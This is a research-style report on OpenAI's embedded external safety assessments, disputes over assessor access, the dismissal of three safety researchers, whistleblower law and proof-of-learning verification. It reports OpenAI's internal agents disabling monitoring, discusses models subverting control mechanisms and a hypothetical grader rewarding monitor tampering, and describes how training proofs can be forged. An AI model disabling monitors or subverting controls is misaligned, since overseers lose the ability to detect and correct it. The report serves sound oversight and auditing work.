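Anthropic let one organisation investigate a broad question in its autumn assessment, while OpenAI has given four organisations a narrower task each. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. They will look mainly at how models behave during training and internal use. None has been assigned to measure how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are or how fast they are improving, so the programme won't test the kind of claim that METR examined at Anthropic.

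### What each assessor examines

| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
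| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | One report, with nothing about models that stay internal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Some lessons, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. That is two person-years of work, which would cost about $600,000 at an assumed $300,000 per person per year. It is roughly four times the effort METR put into its assessment of Anthropic.

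OpenAI chose the training run that METR will study, but METR decides what to look for in it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the two have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter pilot, in which Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

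Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so its public report will leave out the model outsiders know least about. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator with subpoena power could ask for those findings, so the pilot may be more useful to a government than to the public.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well help OpenAI train safer models, but a regulator should give its findings less weight as an independent check.

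### The pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, but the agreements provide much less. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

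OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both statements can be true even if the programme falls short of the pledge, since an assessor can have deep access to a few tools and models and none to the rest.

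OpenAI says the agreements fulfill commitments it made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge. He takes the omission as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge. He also credits OpenAI for choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to admit any.

"Employee-like" is vague, because employees of a large company can't open every file either. A regulator could make the standard measurable by picking an ordinary safety researcher at OpenAI, listing the systems and message channels that person can open, and comparing the list with what an assessor can open. An inspector could do this from the company's access settings in a day or two.

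### How one finding would pass through Apollo's rules

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Models don't attempt subversion even in demanding tests, including red-teaming.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI was using the model for its own work.
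4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims. Under the main publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

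Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an automatic grader used in reinforcement learning gave full marks to some attempts in which the model had switched off a monitor. If true, this would disprove the first claim.

NPR reports that Apollo may talk freely with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees who approach it. So an engineer who isn't on the approved list probably couldn't discuss a problem with Apollo in any substance without OpenAI knowing. That may discourage people, particularly since Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal from OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

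Apollo would then need proof, which it could look for itself if it had the transcripts and scores from that part of training. If the grader rewarded tampering in one attempt in 200, a random sample of 1,000 attempts should contain about five cases, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1%. Apollo could then publish the result as its own finding, having used the engineer's statement only as a tip.

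OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential details, such as how the grader worked. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove evidence for that finding. The published report might therefore state that training sometimes rewarded tampering, without showing how often or on which tasks. Apollo could add that the redactions make it hard for readers to judge how serious the problem was.

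If the transcripts fall outside Apollo's scope, publication depends on OpenAI's written confirmation. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something relevant to training incentives, but presumably not what the engineer said. OpenAI might refuse because the statement was damaging or wrong, or because nobody had time to check it. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many confirmations it requested and how many it received, which would show whether refusals were rare or common.

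The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeat gossip. Its drawbacks are greatest for facts that leave few records. For example, a manager might have verbally cancelled a test because a deadline was close. Only the people present could tell Apollo, so OpenAI would effectively decide whether the public found out.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Apollo's right to describe its own restrictions offsets some of that control. It lets readers know when an assessment was limited, but they still can't see the missing evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed.

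### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo used that right within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and objected to Apollo raising the matter publicly while discussions were continuing.

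The public description of the agreement doesn't show who is right. It promises "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, which suggests more than one model but leaves the selection to OpenAI. Chen's word "initial" also allows for wider access later. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said even the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

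If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't test the first claim properly. If training had ten parts and one rewarded subversion, an assessor shown one part at random would have a 10% chance of seeing the problem, and OpenAI doesn't have to choose at random. Nightingale concluded that the access offered was insufficient to assess the claims assigned to Apollo. Apollo could still usefully report what it found in the part it saw, as long as nobody presented the result as a verdict on all of OpenAI's training.

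The dispute also affects OpenAI's case against government-led oversight. Faisal reports that the company thinks the US government lacks enough expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and proposes third-party assessors instead. The shortage is real, but it doesn't mean the company should set the terms. A government could hire the same assessors and give them a legal right to the records.

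### How much access a given conclusion needs

Before these programmes began, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only send queries to a finished model and read the answers will miss a lot. An auditor with the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently, study the calculations behind an answer, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Training data, code and internal documents help the auditor trace a problem to its cause.

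Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. Querying the model can't show, for example, whether a company's monitors cover all its internal agents.

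How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. For Apollo's four, the requirements might look like this.

| Claim | What would disprove it | Access needed to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave no incentive to subvert | Higher scores for attempts that evaded a control | Graders, scores and transcripts from every stage |
| Strong tests don't elicit subversion | One test in which the model attempts it | Many queries, much computing time and permission to modify the model |
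| No attempts during internal use | One confirmed attempt | Complete logs of internal use |
| OpenAI would detect the reasoning | A planted or real case that the monitors missed | Raw chains of thought and the monitors themselves |

Finding nothing of the kind is weaker evidence. If Apollo reads the records of 30,000 randomly chosen internal sessions and finds no attempt at subversion, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 10,000 sessions. If there were ten million sessions in total, OpenAI's models could still have made up to about 1,000 attempts. Automated monitors can search all ten million, but then the third conclusion depends on the fourth claim.

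The experiments by Goyal and colleagues support giving assessors the kind of access that suits the question they are investigating, since internal access mattered most for one auditing task, while extra queries and computing mattered most for another. By analogy, Apollo may need computing time more than internal access to elicit subversion, but it may need internal access to be sure that it is testing the right model. The experiments can't show how many queries or how much computing Apollo would need for a frontier model.

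*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for the overall strength of an audit. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

OpenAI's pilots seem closest to the bottom of this scale. They last for weeks or months, cover selected systems, and rely largely on records OpenAI supplies. Such an audit can be very good at catching honest mistakes, which are probably more common than fraud. To rule out deception, an auditor would also need to choose the records, return without notice, and compare the records with evidence the company doesn't control, such as a cloud supplier's bills.

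### Testing claims or producing evidence

Apollo's plan reflects the method in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, in which the developer states its safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo borrows much of this approach from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make the four claims confidently to continue safely.

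OpenAI had adopted similar language a week earlier. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its risks, conditions, assumptions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence is sound and whether its teams followed the conditions.

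Ajeya Cotra had already objected to this approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that companies' current claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra also argues that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses, finding inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

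Cotra gives three reasons for publishing it. Developers would learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists with less to gain from fast development could help set standards. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators were competent and whether they were too friendly to the company.

OpenAI has already disclosed that its internal agents were able to disable monitoring, but the short version of Apollo's third claim doesn't specify whether those episodes count as attempted subversion. If they do, the claim is false for at least some models, and establishing that doesn't require six people working for four months. If they don't, perhaps because the agents interpreted their instructions as allowing it, the claim depends on a judgement about what a model intended.

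Developers can, however, make claims that are easier to test. OpenAI could state that in a named training run, fewer than one in 10,000 attempts earned a higher score by evading a control. It would have to define evasion and let Apollo select attempts at random, and Apollo could then test the claim with a sample of about 30,000. This would give a regulator a definite statement for which it could hold the company responsible, which an open-ended investigation may not provide.

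Checking claims one by one finds only the failures somebody thought to deny in advance. Cotra's approach is better at finding the others. METR's agreement with OpenAI is closer to Cotra's approach, because METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. The programme may therefore give a rough comparison of the two methods. The methods also work well together, because investigators can discover a new kind of failure and the developer can then make a specific claim about how often it occurs.

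Neither method allows everything to be published. Cotra acknowledges that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Still, these assessments are mostly about controlling models rather than improving them, so OpenAI has less reason for redacting the reports than Anthropic had for redacting METR's.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, asks how to make sure that evaluators' access to companies produces useful results. The distinction between access and evidence applies to both methods. An assessor with permission to read a million transcripts may read only the few hundred that the company recommends. Access produces evidence when the assessor draws the sample, records how many transcripts were missing, and decides beforehand what result would count against the company.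 Regulators should therefore ask for these details before asking how many people had badges and laptops.

### What an outsider can check in OpenAI's perplexity data

After announcing the agreements, OpenAI also published the series on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". This is the same evidence as the pretraining loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code, because perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

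Anyone can check the calculations made from the published series, including whether progress sped up in 2026 and how much the answer depends on one or two models. Checking the figures themselves is harder, because outsiders have neither the test code nor the unreleased models. They could try to measure the released models on other code if OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for text the user supplies. But released models have usually been trained further after pretraining, which changes how well they predict raw text, so a mismatch wouldn't prove the published figures wrong.

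An assessor inside OpenAI could check a figure by running the pretrained checkpoint on new code that the assessor chooses. If −ln *p* has a standard deviation of about 2 across tokens, the average over a million tokens would have a standard error of about 0.002. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real error would be somewhat larger, but still small compared with the fall of 0.156 a year since early 2026. At the price of Mythos Preview, each measurement would cost $25.

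New code matters because a later model may have seen the original test code during training, and would then predict it unusually well without being better in general. The assessor should also check that OpenAI counted tokens the same way for every model, since a model that divides text into longer tokens has a higher loss per token for the same skill. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem.

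A successful rerun would confirm the points on the chart, but the chart could still omit a stronger model. None of the four assessments includes a rerun. METR could most easily add one because it will already have checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI would also have to supply the pretrained versions.

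## The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers and the protection of whistleblowers

Assessors who work inside a company need employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

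### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information, and the Journal reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later described a pattern of misconduct. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denied any retaliation. It said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

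The three responded on 8 October with an open letter and posts on X, and each described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said the company objected to "the way I communicated with METR" without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni said OpenAI had complained about too much talking to outside safety groups. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. Wang said the reason was an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. Wang then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

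The two sides disagree more about whether the rules allowed the researchers' actions than about what happened. Wang acknowledges opening the email, and Korbak and Balesni acknowledge talking to outsiders. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the letter says staff were still working out the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, which would make a clear breach harder to prove. The three researchers also deny being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They say the article damaged their attempt to get companies to limit models that nobody can monitor.

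OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, who received it or which rule each broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. METR declined to comment. Outsiders also don't know whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs. That information would be some of the best evidence of whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

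The dismissals could have the chilling effect that the letter describes even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to do. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, so it could start by publishing those rules.

### The exit agreements of 2024

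OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The Decoder reported that the company had also dismissed two safety researchers that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information.

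In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. The letter influenced the debate in California, where the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047, a safety bill, by quoting it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill but signed SB 53 in September 2025.

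SB 53 bans contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. An exit agreement like Kokotajlo's could no longer stop those employees from reporting such risks to the Attorney General. It might still stop them from criticising the company in a newspaper, because SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure.

### One engineer and two disclosures

Suppose a developer tells California that its best internal model can't give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and an engineer has seen test results showing that it can. The engineer could tell a regulator or a private evaluator such as METR. The table shows how three sets of rules would apply to each disclosure.

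| Law | Telling a regulator | Telling a private evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and the general labour code | Protected if the engineer reasonably believes the statement broke the law | Not protected |
| EU whistleblower directive | Protected if the engineer reasonably believes the company broke the AI Act and an EU country's law governs the job | Not protected, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel |
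| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Would be protected if the engineer reasonably believes the model is a substantial and specific danger | Would not be protected |

### California

California's general labour code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. Because SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, this protection covers a report that the company lied about the biological test. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that this lets employees correct a company's safety statements for the first time, although only to the authorities. Employees can also report that a company failed to disclose a serious incident.

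SB 53 adds protection for warnings about dangers that break no law, but only for a "covered employee". The code on FindLaw defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. LawAI thinks a court could read "covered employee" broadly enough to include anyone working on information security, or so narrowly that only part of the safety team qualifies. An engineer who builds training software and sees a dangerous result can't be sure of being covered.

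A covered employee may report such a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send that office their summaries on internal models. "Federal authority" may not include members of Congress. An employee who reported a danger only to that office or to a member of Congress could therefore lose the protection.

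Many understatements have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If a company told the public that AI had sped up its research by 50% when its own figures showed that the speed had doubled, SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported it. The employee might be protected if the company had told investors the same thing, because the labour code also covers reports of breaches of federal law, including securities law. SB 53 also requires the company to be a frontier developer, and in January 2026 LawAI knew of only two companies that publicly met that definition, OpenAI and xAI.

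None of these rules protects an engineer who discloses information to METR. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says that existing law protects Californians who disclose information to the government or within their company, but not those who disclose it to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have that protection. According to LawAI's analysis, SB 53 also doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, so a developer could cut off an evaluator that went to the Attorney General.

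Where SB 53 does apply, it gives employees quite strong protection in court. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must consider its chilling effect on other staff. By contrast, the state's own fine is at most $10,000, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

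Under these rules, if one of the three had reported concerns to a government agency and then sued, OpenAI would have had to give a court the specific reasons for the dismissals, which it has not given the public. Neither side's public statements mention such a report. The three might still argue that raising concerns with their managers contributed to the dismissals, since SB 53 also protects internal reports. They would have to show that those concerns amounted to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be specific enough.

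Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee receives a monthly update, and officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any in which they are accused. This channel could correct an honest mistake quickly, before anyone calls a regulator. It is less useful when senior managers approved the false statement, because nobody outside the company has to see the report. LawAI also points out that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if there is "reasonable cause" for that belief, which is a higher standard.

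### The European directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, former staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a tool that accepts anonymous reports about developers of general-purpose models and lets officials send follow-up questions through a secure mailbox. Follow-up questions are useful because first reports often lack details an investigator needs, such as the name of the checkpoint or the date of the test.

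An engineer in Paris who reported the false statement through the tool would be protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the AI Act. Whether they had such grounds could be hard to judge if the company uses the model only internally, since it is unclear whether the act applies. The engineer wouldn't have to be right about the law, but the company could argue that the belief was unreasonable. An engineer in San Francisco could send the same report, but probably couldn't use French employment law to get their job back.

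The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the danger is imminent. Telling METR in private would normally be neither a public disclosure nor a report to an authority. However, the directive allows a company to hire an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer hired METR to do this, an employee could tell METR about an understated model and have the same protection as if they had told the company itself.

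### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still a bill when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August 2026. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 victims. It would also bar companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The bill covers outside reports only if they go to federal agencies or Congress, so it would not protect the engineer who went to METR.

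In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment can take effect only if it is in the final text that both chambers pass. Until then, workers at private AI companies have no federal protection written for this situation.

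### Knowing that a record is missing

The engineer's testimony is valuable because an inspector can check only the records that exist or that someone knows to ask for. Suppose a company runs 200,000 computing jobs in a quarter and an inspector examines 1,000 of them at random. The inspector has a 0.5% chance of picking any particular job, such as a test the company left out of its report. An employee who remembers the project's name and the week it ran might reduce the search to a few dozen jobs. If the company has deleted the log, the employee can tell the inspector to look for a gap in the logs and compare it with the cloud supplier's bill.

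Insiders are especially useful for exposing a company's false claim that it has declared all its models, because a company can't train a large model without many people knowing. Suppose 40 employees know about an undeclared model, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 33%.

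Using the same numbers, a regulator who first thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden model should lower that to about 1.4% if nobody comes forward when employees feel free to report, but only to about 7% if they are afraid. Real employees influence one another, so the true figures would differ. Still, protecting whistleblowers makes reports more likely and also makes the absence of reports more reassuring.

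### What an employee can get wrong

Most employees see only part of a company's work. An engineer may know that one test gave an alarming result, but not that another team repeated it and found a fault in the grading. Someone working on pretraining may never see how the company uses the finished model. An investigator should therefore treat an employee's report as a reason to request particular records, not as proof of what they contain.

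Employees can also misjudge what a model can do. An impressive answer may come from a problem the model saw in training, or may depend on an expert's hints. Pace is even harder for them to judge, as the informal polls of Anthropic's staff showed. Employees are much more reliable on simple facts, such as "we ran this test in May and left it out", than on how dangerous a model is.

Former employees have less to fear, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon, who quit in September, would testify to the City Council in October at its speaker's request. Anthropic's December charts include an internal model dated November, and someone who left in September would probably know little about it.

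Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small team. If only five people could open a test result, a report that quotes it narrows the source to those five, and access logs may show which of them opened it that week. LawAI expects companies to be able to identify many internal whistleblowers. SB 53 doesn't explicitly prohibit them from trying, and it sets no confidentiality rules for reports to the Attorney General. An investigator can help by requesting a broad set of records, so the request doesn't reveal which one the employee mentioned.

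### Secrets and mistaken reports

Developers' concerns about rivals and theft also apply to what their staff disclose. If the Bloomberg report is right that the information concerned OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to worry about where it went, even if the people who shared it meant well. An evaluator can also lose the information, as METR's security incidents show. No company could keep its secrets if any employee could lawfully give them to any group that said it worked on safety.

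These reasons are weaker when the recipient is a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality, and when the employee discloses only enough to show that a statement was false. The engineer could tell the Attorney General that the biological test exists, who ran it and what it found, without handing over the model's weights or explaining how the company trained it.

Mistaken reports can also hurt a company, which has to answer questions and find records, and damage the reputations of people who did nothing wrong. The cost of investigating reports is modest. If a regulator received 50 a year and spent 80 hours on each, at an assumed $200 an hour, it would spend $800,000. Requiring reasonable cause discourages careless accusations while protecting employees who make honest mistakes. If employees had to be certain, they would almost never report.

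Legislators could protect more disclosures to private evaluators without protecting every leak. A regulator could approve certain evaluators, require them to keep secrets, and count a disclosure to one of them as a disclosure to the regulator. Companies would know in advance who might receive such reports, and employees could speak to someone able to understand a test result. Approved evaluators would have to pass serious allegations to the regulator, since they have no power to demand a company's records themselves.

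## Proof-of-learning and other proofs of how a model was trained

An employee can tell an inspector which training records to ask for, but the company may have altered the records by then. Cryptography can expose the alteration. In principle, it can also let a developer prove how it trained a model without showing the model to anyone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) noted that developers had no way to prove they had used the computing power needed to train a given model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) observed that rules based on training compute still depend on self-reporting. Several methods now exist, but the ones that need little computation have gaps that a dishonest developer could use, and the most rigorous ones are far too slow for a frontier model.

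### Hashes, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of a checkpoint today and hands over the file next year, an inspector can hash the file and check that the two strings match. This is the simplest kind of cryptographic commitment. If outsiders could guess the file's contents, such as a file that contains only "yes" or "no", the developer adds a long random number before hashing so that nobody can test a guess by hashing it.

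A developer can commit to many files with a single hash by using a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To show later that a particular batch of text was among a million committed batches, the developer reveals that batch and about 20 hashes, and keeps everything else private.

Commitments are quick to compute. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters fill one terabyte at two bytes per parameter, and a server that hashes a gigabyte a second would finish in 17 minutes. But a company can commit to a false training log as easily as to a true one.

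A zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated computation on committed data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer writes the computation as a very large set of equations and commits to every number that appears in it. The verifier sends random challenges, and a developer who cheated will almost certainly answer at least one wrongly. A neural network's computation consists mostly of long sums, which suits a technique called sumcheck that reduces checking a sum of 2^30 terms (about a billion) to 30 short rounds of challenge and answer.

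### How proof-of-learning works

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, avoided this machinery by having the verifier repeat part of the training. They wanted to help owners of stolen models prove that they had trained them, and to help companies check work they had sent to outside computers. The scheme has five steps.

1. The trainer starts from random weights, drawn by a declared method, or from a model that has its own proof.
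2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records which data it used at each step, a hash of those data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.
3. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a date.
4. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random and selects some of the intervals between checkpoints. The original scheme selects those in which the weights changed most.
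5. For each selected interval, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The verifier accepts an interval if

*d*(*W*′, *W*) ≤ *δ*,

where *W* is the recorded set of weights at the end of the interval, *W*′ is the recomputed set, *d* is a measure of distance and *δ* is the tolerance.

Suppose a model has only two weights. They start an interval at (0.500, −0.200), and the trainer records (0.530, −0.240) at the end. The verifier reruns the interval and gets (0.531, −0.238). The straight-line distance between the two results is √(0.001² + 0.002²), or about 0.002, so with a tolerance of 0.005 the verifier accepts the record. Now suppose the trainer secretly used extra data during the interval, and a rerun on the declared data alone gives (0.512, −0.215). This is about 0.031 from the recorded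 weights, so the verifier rejects the record.

Rerunning a random sample of the intervals between saved checkpoints can catch widespread cheating. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the trainer falsified 50 of them, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval. If the trainer falsified only one, the chance is 6%. Rerunning 60 intervals would cost 6% as much as the training, or about $8 million for a run of 10^26 operations that cost $140 million. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would shorten each interval and reduce the cost of 60 reruns to about $800,000. But the weights alone would then fill 10,000 terabytes for a model with 500 billion parameters, and the other numbers needed to resume training could take several times as much storage.

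### Why two honest runs differ

The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round their results, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they split sums of thousands of numbers into parts and combine the parts in an order that varies between chips, and sometimes between runs on the same chip. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct rerun may therefore fail to match the original bit for bit.

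These differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues measured them in two small image classifiers, dividing each difference by the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated a single step, the result was about 0.001. When they repeated all 78,000 steps of the smaller model's training, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, it was about 0.96, meaning the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Software settings that make calculations more repeatable reduced this to about 0.57, but they slowed training and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't help with the larger model.

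A verifier can therefore rerun only short intervals, and must still allow for some error. A single tolerance for all steps has to be wide enough for the noisiest step of honest training, so it is wider than necessary for most steps, and a forger can exploit the difference.

### Forged proofs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly, but they had no general proof of this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, soon produced false records that passed the check, using less computation than honest training.

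*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that those forgeries worked only under certain settings, which the verifier could change. It also found forgeries that took much less computation and worked under a range of settings, including one kind that passed even when the verifier checked every recorded interval. Having the verifier check the intervals with the largest changes was another weakness, because a forger could influence which intervals it would pick. All seven inventors of proof-of-learning co-wrote the paper.

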